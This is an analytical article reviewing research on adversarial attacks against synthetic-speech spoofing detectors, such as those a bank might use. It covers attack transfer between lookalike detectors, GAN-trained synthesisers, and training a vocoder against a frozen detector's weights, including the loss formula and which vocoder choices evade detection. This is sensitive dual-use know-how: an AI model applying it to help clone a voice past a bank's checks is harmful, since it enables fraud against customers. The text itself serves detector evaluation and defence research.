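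The rule behind the table comes from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018). For a small change to the input, an attack on a lookalike achieves a fraction of the effect it would have with full knowledge of the target, and that fraction is the cosine between the lookalike's gradient and the target's. In a linear detector the gradient is the weight vector. In a neural network it varies from clip to clip, so the rule is only an approximation and becomes less accurate as the changes get larger. Demontis and colleagues tested the rule on classifiers of handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, and found that attacks transferred better from lookalikes whose gradients were more closely aligned with the target's.

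There are several reasons to expect a shared architecture to improve the alignment, the most basic being that the architecture includes the input features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes two hypothetical classifiers that use entirely separate features. An attack tailored to one would not affect the other, which would mean a cosine of zero in the example above. An attack on a model that uses all the features should affect both. Layers also matter because they determine which patterns a network can pick up easily. A network that scans a spectrogram for local patterns and one that compares distant moments in a clip may rely on different flaws even if both are trained on the same data.

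The direct evidence on architecture in these studies comes from image classifiers. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that attacks transferred appreciably between variants of the same design in every family it tested. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compared attacks that train a generator against known models, which resembles retraining a synthesiser more than altering a single clip does. One of these attacks worked better on targets whose architecture resembled the known model's, but another, designed to reduce disagreement among several known models, had the highest average success. Copying the target's design is therefore one way to get good transfer, but perhaps not the best.

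Detectors with different designs can also share blind spots. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that classifiers trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to pick up the same fragile cues, because the cues are in the data. The 2021 ASVspoof detectors' shared reliance on the non-speech parts of recordings may be an example. If cues come mostly from the data, keeping the architecture secret protects a detector less than one might hope. However, a reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), found that attacks hardly transferred between image models trained on different kinds of task, such as classifying labelled pictures and reconstructing hidden parts of pictures. By analogy, a lookalike detector trained from scratch might be a poor guide to one built on a self-supervised speech model. The analogy is loose, though, since designers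 usually retrain such detectors on labelled examples of spoofed speech.

### What the architecture leaves out

An attacker who copies the architecture still has to train the copy, and its weights will depend on the random starting values and the training clips as well as the architecture. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, cites research in which different models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did not develop similar weights. The survey suggests that similar weights may occur only with simpler datasets.

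An attack can transfer between detectors with different weights. If two networks differ only in the order of their internal units, they have the same scores and the same gradients with respect to the input, even though a number-by-number comparison of their weights finds little in common. The attacker needs a lookalike whose scores respond to changes in the sound as the target's do. The right architecture makes that possible but does not guarantee it. Demontis and colleagues illustrate how an attack tuned to a very flexible model can exploit a quirk of one training run, then fail against the same kind of model trained on other data. In their experiments, simpler lookalikes often worked better because they had fewer such quirks. An attacker who copies a large, complicated detector could therefore do worse than one who builds a simpler one.

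GAN training adds a further mismatch. A bank's detector would normally be trained on speech from many synthesisers and then left unchanged. A discriminator with the same layout learns from a single synthesiser that keeps changing, so its own weights keep changing too. The discriminator may concentrate on the synthesiser's current flaws and never learn some of the cues that the bank's detector uses. Training against a fixed copy of the real weights, as Cui and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires much more than knowledge of the architecture.

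The attacker also can't check how good the lookalike is, because calculating the cosine requires the real detector's gradient. Without at least some answers from the real system, the attacker can't tell a cosine of 0.6 from one of 0.1. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), another image study, found cases where two models had learned such similar features that even narrowly tailored attacks transferred. It concludes that an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't count on finding such a close match, and will prefer lookalikes whose attacks work broadly. Knowing the architecture makes a close match more likely, but how much more likely depends on the detector and on what the attacker can use to train the copy.

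## What did the 2019 experiment on exposed detectors find?

Yuan and Duan tested one speech synthesiser on three detectors. A public baseline that wasn't used in the synthesiser's training made hardly any mistakes. The other two detectors, which closely resembled a discriminator used in that training, did little better than chance. Yuan and Duan concluded that detectors "can be very vulnerable" when their structures are disclosed. But the two conditions differed in many ways besides disclosure, so the results can't isolate its effect.

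### The synthesiser

The synthesiser has two separately trained networks and a final step that converts their output to sound. The first network turns text into a coarse mel-spectrogram, whose frequency bands roughly follow human hearing. It also takes an embedding of the target speaker's voice, so it can imitate many people. The second network fills in the missing detail to produce a full spectrogram. This contains the strength of each frequency but not its phase, so the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which has no weights to train, estimates phases that fit and builds a sound wave.

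Each network had its own discriminator, which compared real and generated spectrograms. Yuan and Duan used Wasserstein GANs because they got better results with them than with original GANs. A Wasserstein discriminator, usually called a critic, can give any number as a score, not just a probability between 0 and 1. Its training widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated spectrograms, with a limit on how steeply the score can change. The synthesiser's training narrows that gap, while a reconstruction loss keeps the words and voice right.

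The synthesiser was trained on VCTK, a public collection of read English, excluding one speaker whose texts were missing. The other 108 speakers had about half an hour of speech each. The synthesiser had therefore trained on every voice it later imitated, a big advantage that an attacker with only a voicemail greeting would not have.

Yuan and Duan first tried the synthetic speech on two speaker verifiers, using no knowledge of their internals. One used i-vectors, an older statistical method, and accepted 54.69% of the synthetic clips on average. The other, a version of Google's neural verifier GE2E, accepted 68.34%. The i-vector result is more informative, because that verifier's EER on real speech was only 1.75%, against 18.74% for GE2E. Yuan and Duan suspect that they trained GE2E on too little data, since they had fewer than 100 speakers and its inventors used 18,000. The i-vector verifier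 accepted about 37% of clips from the least-trained version of the synthesiser and 66% from the most-trained.

### The hidden and the known detectors

For the hidden-structure condition, Yuan and Duan chose one of two baseline detectors the ASVspoof 2019 organisers supplied to entrants. This detector, a Gaussian mixture model on cepstral features, was trained on the ASVspoof 2019 logical-access data. Its EER was 0.47% on Yuan and Duan's speech and 3.74% on clips from other high-quality TTS systems, taken from the demonstration page for Google's Tacotron systems.

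For the known-structure condition, the researchers used two variants of their own discriminator as detectors. They removed an average pooling layer, which condenses neighbouring values into their mean, from one variant and inserted an extra convolutional layer into the other. The EERs on their synthetic speech were 42.56% without the pooling layer and 36.21% with the extra layer.

The table shows these figures as numbers of clips. The last column is a rough estimate for a bank willing to reject at most 5 of every 100 real clips. Yuan and Duan did not publish the detector's scores, so the estimate assumes that the scores of real and synthetic speech form bell curves of equal width.

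| Detector | Synthetic speech | EER | Accepted per 100 at the EER threshold | Accepted per 100 if only 5% of real clips are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Gaussian mixture | Yuan and Duan's | 0.47% | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Hidden Gaussian mixture | Tacotron demonstrations | 3.74% | 4 | 3 |
| Variant without pooling layer | Yuan and Duan's | 42.56% | 43 | 90 |
| Variant with extra layer | Yuan and Duan's | 36.21% | 36 | 83 |

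At its EER threshold, the variant without the pooling layer accepts 43% of synthetic clips and rejects 43% of real ones. A bank could not turn away that many customers, so it would need a more lenient threshold, which would let nearly all the synthetic speech through. The EER therefore understates how badly this detector would fail in use.

The experiment did not combine a verifier with a detector. At its EER threshold, the hidden detector would have stopped more than 99% of the synthetic clips, however well they imitated the customer. With the variant that lacks the pooling layer, the share passing both checks could have been anywhere from zero to about 43%, depending on how many of the clips that passed the detector also passed the verifier.

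### What differed between the two conditions

Yuan and Duan changed the detector but kept the attacker's knowledge and the synthesiser the same, so the difference of 42 percentage points between 0.47% and 42.56% does not measure the effect of disclosure.

Yuan and Duan also reversed the order of a real attack, in which the attacker starts with the bank's detector and trains a synthesiser against it. They made their detectors from their synthesiser's discriminator, so a "known" structure was one that resembled the discriminator. An attacker who happened to choose a discriminator similar to the bank's detector would have got the same result without any leak.

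The hidden detector was not secret either. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019), the paper describing the dataset, gives the detector's design down to the number of bell curves in each mixture, and the training data is public. Yuan and Duan didn't use this information. They could have tested disclosure directly by training a second version of the synthesiser against a copy of the hidden detector, but they report no such attempt.

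The detectors differ in several ways that could explain the gap. The baseline takes cepstral features computed from a finished sound wave, while the original discriminators took spectrograms. The baseline is a statistical mixture model, while the variants are convolutional networks. The training data probably differed too, although the paper does not specify what the variants were trained on.

### Why the hidden detector did so well

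A comparison in the ASVspoof 2019 data largely explains the 0.47%. Two of the attacks, A10 and A11, use the same Tacotron-type synthesiser and differ only in how they turn the spectrogram into sound. A10 uses WaveRNN, a neural vocoder, and A11 uses Griffin-Lim, as Yuan and Duan did. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues measured the same baseline detector's EER as 18.97% on A10 and 0.12% on A11. Both attacks fooled the speaker verifier in their tests about equally.

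This detector therefore catches Griffin-Lim speech almost every time, even when a much better synthesiser has produced the spectrogram. Its training data included no Griffin-Lim speech, since the six synthesis systems used other methods. Yuan and Duan's adversarial training could do little to prevent detection, because it improved the spectrograms and Griffin-Lim added its flaws afterwards. The baseline's features don't contain phase either, but they are computed from the finished sound, in windows less than half as long as the synthesiser's. Badly estimated phases can change the strengths measured in those windows.

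About 19 in 100 A10 clips get through at the EER threshold, compared with roughly 1 in 800 A11 clips. An attacker who swapped Griffin-Lim for a neural vocoder might therefore have done far better without learning anything about the detector. The low figure in Yuan and Duan's hidden condition is better evidence that the vocoder was weak than that hiding the detector helped.

The baseline was not a strong detector in general. Its EER was 8.09% over all 13 attacks in the evaluation set and above 6% on six of them. According to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), a separate paper on the challenge results, 27 of the 48 teams in the logical-access contest beat the baseline, and the winning entry's EER was 0.22%.

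A07, one of the attacks that the baseline handled badly, itself used adversarial training. It first makes speech with a conventional vocoder, then passes the sound through a network trained against four discriminators, which examine the wave, two descriptions of its spectrum, and its phase. The baseline's EER was 12.86% on A07 and 0.00% on A03, which uses the same vocoder and a similar pipeline but no such network. The comparison is loose because the detector's training data included A03 but not A07. Still, it suggests that adversarial training on the sound wave can help speech evade a detector that the attacker never used. The benefit did not extend to the other baseline, which differs only in its features and had an EER of 0.00% on A07.

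The detector's training data may also have helped it for reasons unrelated to synthesis quality. The real clips in that data come from VCTK. Yuan and Duan also trained their synthesiser on VCTK speech, but they don't say where the real half of their test set came from. If it was VCTK, the detector was tested on recordings made in the same quiet chamber as its training examples, and possibly on some of those examples. That would make real speech unusually easy to recognise and lower the EER.

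Silence is another possible shortcut. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) found that real clips in the ASVspoof 2019 data tend to start and end with longer silences than synthetic ones. A small network given only the length of the opening silence had an EER of 15.1%. Trimming the silences from the test clips raised the EER of a stronger network, trained on the original clips, from about 7% to 35%.

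They did not test the Gaussian mixture baseline, which ignores the order of windows and so cannot measure how long a silence lasts. The share of silent windows in a clip might still affect the clip's score. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) cites later work that traced the problem to both the proportion of silence and its content, and found a lower proportion of silence in TTS speech. Yuan and Duan do not report how much silence their real and synthetic clips contained, so this cue could have helped or hindered the detector.

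The hidden detector made about eight times as many errors on the Tacotron clips as on Yuan and Duan's speech. Training against a discriminator therefore gave their speech no visible general advantage, though the vocoder may have masked a small one. Tacotron 2 was designed to use a neural vocoder, so at least some of the demonstration clips probably had fewer of the flaws that Griffin-Lim adds. Yuan and Duan would have needed to test the same synthesiser without adversarial training to find out whether it had helped at all.

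### Whether the two variants were working detectors

Yuan and Duan tested the hidden detector on two kinds of synthetic speech but each variant on only one, so the paper doesn't show that either variant could detect any other kind. If the variant without the pooling layer had scored an EER of 5% on the Tacotron clips, its reported EER of 42.56% would have been good evidence that the synthesiser had learned to evade this kind of detector specifically, whereas 45% on those clips would have meant that the variant was simply a poor detector.

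A Wasserstein critic may be a weak detector because it learns to separate the averages of two groups rather than individual clips. Suppose four real clips score 1, 1, 1 and 9, and four synthetic clips all score 2. The real clips have the higher average, 3 against 2, but a threshold between 1 and 2 accepts every synthetic clip and rejects three of the four real ones. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes an example in which even a theoretically optimal critic gives its highest scores to unrealistic samples. Such a critic can still be useful in training, because the generator can use its gradient to improve.

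Ordinary discriminators can also be unreliable on new data. As a generator improves, more of its output looks real but is still labelled "fake", and the discriminator may memorise its training examples as a result. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) demonstrates this on simple artificial data, where a discriminator trained on a small sample failed on new points from the same source.

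How much these problems matter depends on how Yuan and Duan trained the variants, which they do not explain in the paper. They refer readers to the source code for the layers of the original discriminators, but do not say which of the two discriminators they based the variants on or what speech they used for training.

The researchers may have trained each variant from scratch on real speech and the finished synthesiser's output. The variants would then have failed on a synthesiser whose output they were trained on, which would be a striking result. Alternatively, the researchers may have trained the variants alongside the synthesiser as additional critics. The variants' scores would then have the weaknesses just described, and their weights would have been fitted partly to earlier, cruder versions of the speech. If the researchers instead used a public dataset, the variants had no training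 examples from Yuan and Duan's synthesiser, and detectors often fail on unfamiliar synthesisers even when no details of the detector have leaked. And if they copied most of the weights from the original discriminator, the experiment exposed more than the architecture.

Even training on the right synthesiser might not be enough if the examples came from a single training run. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023), image classifiers often needed output from several separately trained copies of a generator to reliably recognise a new copy's output. The researchers chose 3 copies for a simple design and 15 for a more advanced one. Yuan and Duan had three versions of their synthesiser, trained for different lengths of time, and do not say which one made the clips for the detector tests.

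It is also unclear what input the variants received. In their introduction, Yuan and Duan criticise an earlier attack because the verifier it fooled took mel-spectrograms instead of sound, which they call "impractical in real life". Their own discriminators took spectrograms. If the variants received these directly from the synthesiser, the same criticism applies, and the variants could not have detected the flaws that Griffin-Lim adds.

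There appears to be no published replication that would resolve these questions. The 2020 overview by Das and colleagues covers attacks on detectors by Saito's group and by Liu and colleagues, but not Yuan and Duan's.

### The best case for disclosure as the cause

Yuan and Duan's reading is much stronger, and fits the results well, if the variants were competent detectors trained from scratch on finished sound. The Gaussian mixture baseline detected nearly every clip, so the speech still had flaws. The variants missed many of the same clips, as one would expect if the synthesiser had learned to remove only the flaws that this type of network can find. Each variant also differed from the original discriminator by a layer, so in that case the attacker would not have needed an exact copy of the target.

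Other work makes parts of this explanation plausible. *LG Uplus System with Multi-Speaker IDs and Discriminator-based Sub-Judges* (2025) describes a spoof-resistant speaker verifier that reuses discriminator designs from popular vocoders as additional detectors of synthetic speech. A discriminator's design can evidently be useful in a detector, although here it only assists a much larger network. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) found that the critic used in training strongly influenced the performance of image generators. Two generators trained against the same critic architecture were about equally far from a set of held-out images. If speech synthesisers behave similarly, a critic's architecture could determine which flaws remain in their output.

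However, the same numbers would appear if the variants were poor at detecting any synthetic speech and the baseline were good at detecting Griffin-Lim. That explanation requires no learning about the target, and the A10 and A11 results support half of it. The experiment gives a good reason to investigate disclosure, but it provides very little evidence that disclosure has an effect or how large that effect would be.

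### A controlled version of the experiment

The easiest check would be to run the two variants on synthetic speech from other systems, such as the Tacotron clips. If they accepted about 40% of those as well, the known-structure result would be weak evidence about disclosure, because the variants might be poor detectors in general. Low error rates would rule out that objection but wouldn't show how much an attacker gains from knowing the architecture.

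To measure that, a researcher could train two detectors, A and B, with different architectures on the same clips. Both would take finished audio as input, and the real and synthetic clips would contain similar amounts of silence. Both would have to catch ordinary synthetic speech from several systems before the experiment began. The researcher would then freeze their weights and set each threshold to reject, for example, 5% of real speech.

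Next, the researcher would train three versions of one synthesiser from the same starting point and with the same amount of computing. The first would have no discriminator, the second would have one with A's architecture, and the third would have one with B's. The attacker would train these discriminators without access to the detectors' weights, training clips or outputs. Finally, the researcher would test all three versions on both detectors. The percentages below are invented.

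| Synthesiser trained with | Accepted by detector A | Accepted by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 5% | 8% |
| A's architecture | 30% | 20% |
| B's architecture | 18% | 35% |

An attacker who knows nothing about detector A can still get 18% of clips past it by training against another design, such as B's. Knowing A's architecture raises this to 30%, so disclosure adds 12 percentage points. The rise from 5% without adversarial training to 18% is the benefit of adversarial training in general. By the same calculation, disclosing B's architecture adds 15 points.

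This layout also reveals a weak detector, which would accept a lot of speech from all three synthesisers, including the one trained without a discriminator. Yuan and Duan's results for their own speech form one row of such a table, with one synthesiser and three detectors. Their results lack the top row, a baseline that Cui and colleagues included in their 2026 vocoder experiment.

With 1,000 synthetic clips per cell, random variation in which clips were drawn would give the 12-point difference a standard error of about 2 points. Variation between training runs could easily be larger, so the researcher would need to train each detector and synthesiser several times.

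The whole experiment should be run both with Griffin-Lim and with a neural vocoder trained jointly with the rest of the synthesiser. Griffin-Lim adds flaws in the last step that even an attacker who knows the detector's architecture can do little about, so disclosure might appear to have little effect. With a trainable vocoder, the attacker can act on whatever the discriminator detects in the finished audio.

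Testing more detectors could show how closely the attacker's copy has to match the target. Yuan and Duan tried only near-copies of their discriminator, each with one layer added or removed. The researcher could add detectors with several layers changed, then ones with different input features, and finally ones of an entirely different type, all trained on the same data. If false acceptance fell sharply after a few changes, an attacker would need fairly exact knowledge of the design. If it hardly fell, the attacker could do nearly as well by copying any published detector, and the leak would add little.

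## What happens when a synthesiser is trained against a detector's actual weights?

An attacker who has a detector's weights as well as its architecture can train a synthesiser to evade an exact copy of the detector instead of a lookalike. Cui and colleagues did this with research detectors. After they trained a vocoder against one detector, that detector's EER rose from 5.8% to 39.05%, and two detectors whose weights they had not used in the training also got much worse. It is harder to say how much having the weights helped, because retraining a synthesiser for other reasons can also make its speech harder to detect.

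### How a frozen detector guides the vocoder

The synthesiser combines an acoustic model based on FastSpeech 2 with the BigVGAN vocoder. Cui and colleagues changed only the vocoder's weights, to preserve what the acoustic model had learned about language and speakers' voices.

The vocoder learns from the detector much as a GAN's generator learns from its discriminator, except that the detector's own weights stay frozen. If *D* is the detector's estimate of the probability that a clip is synthetic, the vocoder's training minimises this sum:

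total loss = original vocoder loss + λ × detector loss, where detector loss = −log(1 − *D*)

The constant λ sets the weight of evasion relative to sound quality. To target two detectors at once, the researchers replace the detector loss with a weighted sum of the two detectors' losses.

BigVGAN's ordinary training already includes an adversarial loss similar to HiFi-GAN's (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022, *BigVGAN*). The discriminators used for this original loss keep learning, so they may later detect a flaw that they missed at first, but the frozen detector cannot. If the vocoder produces a kind of sound that the detector wrongly scores as real, only the original loss discourages it from making that sound every time.

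The experiment compared three vocoders. The baseline was trained with only the original loss. Starting from the baseline, the researchers trained a second vocoder against RawNet2 and a third against both RawNet2 and TSSD, another network that takes the sound wave directly. They used AASIST only for testing.

All three detectors were trained on the same recordings, half of which were made by the baseline synthesiser. They were therefore specialised in recognising the system that the researchers later modified.

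### Damage beyond the target

The table gives each detector's EER on speech from the three vocoders. The real recordings were the same throughout.

| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.8% | 3.40% | 0.85% |
| Trained against RawNet2 | 39.05% | 38.33% | 21.09% |
| Trained against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.87% | 43.31% | 23.26% |

Training the synthesiser against RawNet2 raised TSSD's EER by 35 percentage points, slightly more than it raised RawNet2's own. AASIST was less affected, but its error rate still rose from under 1% to about 20%. Similarity of design does not explain this pattern, because AASIST builds on RawNet2's feature extractor, yet the attack transferred to it less well than to TSSD. AASIST was also the most accurate of the three on baseline speech, so the cues it uses may simply be more reliable.

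Cui and colleagues count their tests on RawNet2 and TSSD as white-box, meaning the attacker has the detector's weights as well as its architecture. For TSSD, this is true only of the third vocoder. The second vocoder was trained without TSSD, so its success against that detector is a case of transfer.

This allows a rough test of disclosure, with TSSD as the target. The vocoder trained against RawNet2 is what an attacker might make with a lookalike detector, and the one trained against both detectors is what the attacker might make after also obtaining TSSD's weights. Adding TSSD's weights raised TSSD's EER by 5.0 points, from 38.33% to 43.31%. But RawNet2's EER also rose, by 4.8 points, even though its weights had been exposed in both cases. Training against a second detector seems to have made the attack somewhat stronger in general, rather than specifically against TSSD.

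This comparison is limited because it rests on one reported training run per vocoder, and an EER of 38% has little room to rise before it reaches 50%. RawNet2 was also an unusually good substitute for TSSD because both had been trained on the same recordings. The figures suggest that a detector's weights add little for an attacker who already has its training data, but an attacker without that data might gain much more from them.

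### What a bank would see at a fixed threshold

RawNet2's EER of 43.87% on the third vocoder understates how much synthetic speech a bank would let through. In the confusion matrix that Cui and colleagues published for this case, RawNet2 rejected only 5.4% of the real clips but accepted 92.7% of the synthetic ones.

Before the attack, RawNet2 would probably have accepted about 6% of the baseline synthesiser's clips, or a little more, at the threshold behind the confusion matrix. That threshold rejected 5.4% of the real recordings, so it must be slightly lower than the EER threshold for baseline speech, which rejected 5.8% of the same recordings. Training the vocoder against the two detectors raised false acceptance from roughly 6% to 93%, an increase more than twice as large as the rise in EER. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for Yuan and Duan's detectors, false acceptance after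 the attack would have been about 90%.

The paper reports a balanced accuracy of 55%, but its confusion matrix gives about 51%, which is the average of the share of real clips accepted (94.6%) and the share of synthetic clips rejected (7.3%). The two figures probably come from different thresholds. All nine balanced accuracies in the paper are within about one point of 100% minus the corresponding EER, as they would be if the researchers had chosen a new threshold for each test set. The 51% is more relevant to a bank, which has to choose its threshold before the attack, and is about one point above what a detector would score by accepting every clip.

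A fixed threshold can also fail in the opposite direction, by rejecting real speech. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a detector built on a self-supervised speech model. Its EER was 0.21% on familiar data and 11.2% on an unfamiliar collection, but with the threshold unchanged, it rejected 78.7% of the real speech in that collection and accepted only 0.3% of the fakes. A bank would hear about this failure from its customers, but it might not notice an attack like the one on RawNet2, because real callers would still get through.

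A bank could not rely on automatic recalibration to repair the threshold either. Zhou and Wang tried several corrections that use only unlabelled recordings. One cut the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4% on the unfamiliar collection. On another dataset, where 96% of the clips were fake, it made the detector accept everything. The right setting depends on how much of the incoming speech is fake, which an operator under attack does not know.

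The 93% rate applies to the detector alone. Cui and colleagues did not test whether the speech would also pass a speaker verifier, and they leave transmission over real channels to future work. Their result is closest to the case where an attacker already has a good clone of the customer's voice and submits a sound file directly.

### Why the attack improved the sound

Training a vocoder to fool a detector improved its sound quality, even though the detector loss competes with the loss that maintains quality. Cui and colleagues measured the Fréchet audio distance between synthetic and real speech, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of recordings and is lower when they are more alike. It fell from 31.25 for the baseline to 22.95 for the vocoder trained against RawNet2, and to 17.81 for the one trained against both detectors.

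Twenty experts also took part in a listening test modelled on MUSHRA, a format in which people score several versions of a sound side by side. They rated both new vocoders as more realistic than the baseline. An attacker would therefore not have to choose between fooling the detector and fooling a person who reviews the call, at least with this synthesiser.

Cui and colleagues suggest that detectors rely partly on flaws that are also unpleasant to hear, so removing those flaws both helps speech evade detection and makes it sound better. *MSpoofTTS* (Zhao, Vu and Wang, 2026) uses spoof detection purely to improve sound, guiding an existing synthesiser towards more realistic speech without retraining it. However, the listening tests by Saito's group suggest that what detectors measure overlaps only partly with what people hear.

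Better-matched training data may also explain some of the improvement. A vocoder usually learns from spectrograms of real recordings, but in a TTS system it has to work from the acoustic model's imperfect predictions. Kong and colleagues gave HiFi-GAN extra training on predicted spectrograms, without an outside detector, and its listener ratings in a full TTS system rose from 3.91 to 4.18 out of 5, compared with 4.23 for real speech. Cui and colleagues also included the acoustic model's spectrograms when they fine-tuned their vocoder, so their listeners may have heard the same benefit.

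That explanation works less well for the difference between the two new vocoders. Both presumably had the same exposure to predicted spectrograms, yet the one trained against two detectors came closer to real speech. This suggests that the detectors' guidance itself improved the sound, unless the researchers trained that vocoder for longer. They do not report how long they trained either one.

### Would ordinary retraining have done the same?

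The same doubt applies to the EERs. The detectors were trained on synthetic speech from only one synthesiser, with one set of vocoder weights, and they may have learned to recognise traces peculiar to that set. Any further training could have disturbed those traces, even without a detector to guide it. Cui and colleagues did not include the natural control, a vocoder given the same amount of extra training with λ set to zero.

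Detectors can be this narrow. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) reviews detectors trained to recognise the traces that vocoders leave, and reports that they rarely detected synthetic audio from vocoders outside their training set. Three other studies help to show whether further training of the same vocoder, rather than a switch to a different one, would have a similar effect.

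Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Spoofing Attack Augmentation*, trained a TTS system called VITS four times. One version differed from the original in its random starting point, one in its training recordings, and one in its spectrogram, which had half as many frequency bands. None of these changes was meant to evade a detector. They then trained detectors on speech from one version and tested them on speech from the others.

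RawNet2 made almost no errors on the synthesiser version it was trained on, but its EER on the other versions was between 5.87% and 18.00%. Retraining the synthesiser with only a new random starting point raised the EER from zero to 7.93%. Ordinary variation between clips was not the cause, because the EER of a RawNet2 trained on the original synthesiser stayed below 1% when the researchers changed only the random noise that the synthesiser uses to vary its speech. AASIST did much better on the retrained versions, with an EER of at most 2.43%, and a version of AASIST built on a self-supervised model had an EER of at most 1.37%.

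Ge and colleagues mostly fixed the problem by training each detector on three versions of VITS at once. RawNet2's EER on the fourth version was then 2.2%, compared with 6% to 13% when it was trained on only one other version, and AASIST made no errors. If Cui and colleagues had trained their detectors on speech from several runs of the baseline vocoder, the detectors might have been harder to fool.

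A study of speaker verifiers provides another partial control. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned YourTTS, a voice-cloning system, so that a verifier would compute nearly the same embedding from the cloned speech as from the real speaker's recording. The fine-tuning changed the vocoder but did not use a synthetic-speech detector. The researchers then ran the output through a public detector, AASIST on top of a self-supervised model, at a threshold fixed in advance.

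| Speech | Flagged as synthetic | Accepted as real |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 8.05% | 91.95% |
| Original YourTTS | 55.90% | 44.10% |
| YourTTS fine-tuned for speaker identity | 12.55% | 87.45% |

False acceptance almost doubled, to a level not far below the acceptance rate for real speech. Hwang and colleagues think the fine-tuning altered the standard vocoder's usual artefacts, which the detector had learned to detect. They describe the test as a lightweight probe of a single configuration. An important difference from the attack on RawNet2 is that this detector was already missing 44% of the original system's clips. Still, the test shows that changing a vocoder can defeat a detector that had no role in the change.

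In the closest control, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) changed the other half of the synthesiser. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* describes how they fine-tuned the acoustic model of F5-TTS and kept the vocoder, BigVGAN, frozen. They guided the acoustic model with a discriminator that started from random weights and learned alongside it, as in any GAN. They tested the speech on three existing detectors and two collections of recordings. The EER rose in all six combinations, by 0.64 to 18.92 points, while automatic measures of quality, speaker similarity and intelligibility hardly changed.

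Part of the rise came simply from a difference in volume between the fine-tuned system's output and the original's. When Shin and colleagues gave the original system's output the same volume as the fine-tuned system's, the EERs on one of the collections went up too. Volume accounted for 30% to 64% of the increase there, depending on the detector. Cui and colleagues report no such check, so some of the damage in their experiment could have an equally simple cause.

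The next table puts the results for RawNet2 and the AASIST family side by side. AASIST-L is a lighter version of AASIST.

| Study | Change to the synthesiser | Detector | EER before | EER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Vocoder trained against RawNet2's weights | RawNet2 | 5.8% | 39.05% |
| Cui and colleagues | Vocoder trained against RawNet2's weights | AASIST | 0.85% | 21.09% |
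| Ge and colleagues | Whole system retrained, no guidance from a detector | RawNet2 | 0–0.13% | 5.87–18.00% |
| Ge and colleagues | Whole system retrained, no guidance from a detector | AASIST | 0% | 0–2.43% |
| Shin and colleagues, LibriSpeech | Acoustic model trained against a new discriminator | AASIST-L | 28.75% | 47.67% |
| Shin and colleagues, VCTK | Acoustic model trained against a new discriminator | AASIST-L | 28.95% | 31.71% |

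Going by the RawNet2 rows, retraining without guidance might account for as much as half of the rise that Cui and colleagues found. For AASIST, it would account for only about a tenth. The best evidence that the guidance mattered therefore comes from AASIST, even though the attack did not target it.

Even that evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the same shift in scores causes more errors in some detectors than in others. In the VITS experiment, AASIST's scores for familiar synthetic speech did not overlap with those for real speech, so the synthetic scores could have moved a long way before causing errors. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the two groups of scores already overlapped slightly, so the same shift would have caused more errors. The AASIST-L rows show that a large rise is possible without access to the detector, although that detector performed poorly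 from the start and most of the larger rise came from volume.

The guidance very likely had some effect on RawNet2, since every training step pushed the vocoder towards output that RawNet2 would score as real. But the controls change the estimate of how much the attacker gained. If plain retraining would have raised RawNet2's EER to 18%, the guidance added about 21 points instead of 33. And if RawNet2 is like TSSD, an attacker could have got most of those 21 points using guidance from a different detector trained on the same data, without seeing RawNet2's weights.

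Speech that produces a high EER after such an attack can also still be distinguishable from real speech. Shin and colleagues tested this for their own system by continuing to train one of the detectors on the new output. Its EER on that output fell from 19.42% to 1.71% when the additional examples came from the same collection as the test speech, and to 7.46% when they came from another. The detector also got better at recognising speech from the original system, even though the additional examples included none of that speech. Cui and colleagues never retrained RawNet2 on speech from their new vocoders, so the 93% of clips that it accepted may still contain flaws that a retrained detector could learn to find.

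## Which matters most: the architecture, the weights or the training data?

A detector's weights are the most useful part for an attacker to know. Attacks computed with the weights often succeed almost every time, while attacks computed on a substitute detector may work nearly as well or fail completely. Success with a substitute seems to depend more on its training data and input features than on whether its architecture matches the target's, although the only experiment that separates architecture from data used fake faces, not speech.

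Most of this evidence comes from attacks that alter finished recordings. In these attacks, researchers can keep the synthetic clips and the detector the same and change only what the attacker knows, which is harder when the attack involves retraining a synthesiser.

### Why a tiny change can be enough

The attacker looks for the smallest change that raises a rejected clip's score above the threshold. In practice, researchers usually limit the size of the change and look for the one that raises the score most.

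An invented example shows why the change can be so small. Suppose a four-second clip has 64,000 samples, and nudging any sample slightly in one direction raises the score by 0.0001, while nudging it in the other lowers the score by the same amount. An attacker with the weights can calculate the right direction for every sample, so the nudges together move the score by 6.4. Random nudges of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.025.

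A lookalike can be useful even if it is wrong about nearly half of the samples. If it gives the right direction for 55% of them, the helpful nudges outnumber the harmful ones by 6,400 and the score rises by 0.64. That is a tenth of the effect achieved with the weights, but about 25 times the effect of random noise.

### What an attacker gains from the weights

In 2019, Liu and colleagues were the first to test such attacks on spoofing detectors. They used two light convolutional networks, one with 10 million weights and one with about 500,000, and a squeeze-and-excitation network, which learns how much emphasis to give each of its internal channels. They trained all three on spectrograms of the same ASVspoof 2019 recordings. The table shows the detectors' EERs when the attacker used each detector's own weights.

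| Detector | Unaltered clips | Moderate change allowed | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large light convolutional network | 3.9% | 54.4% | 93.1% |
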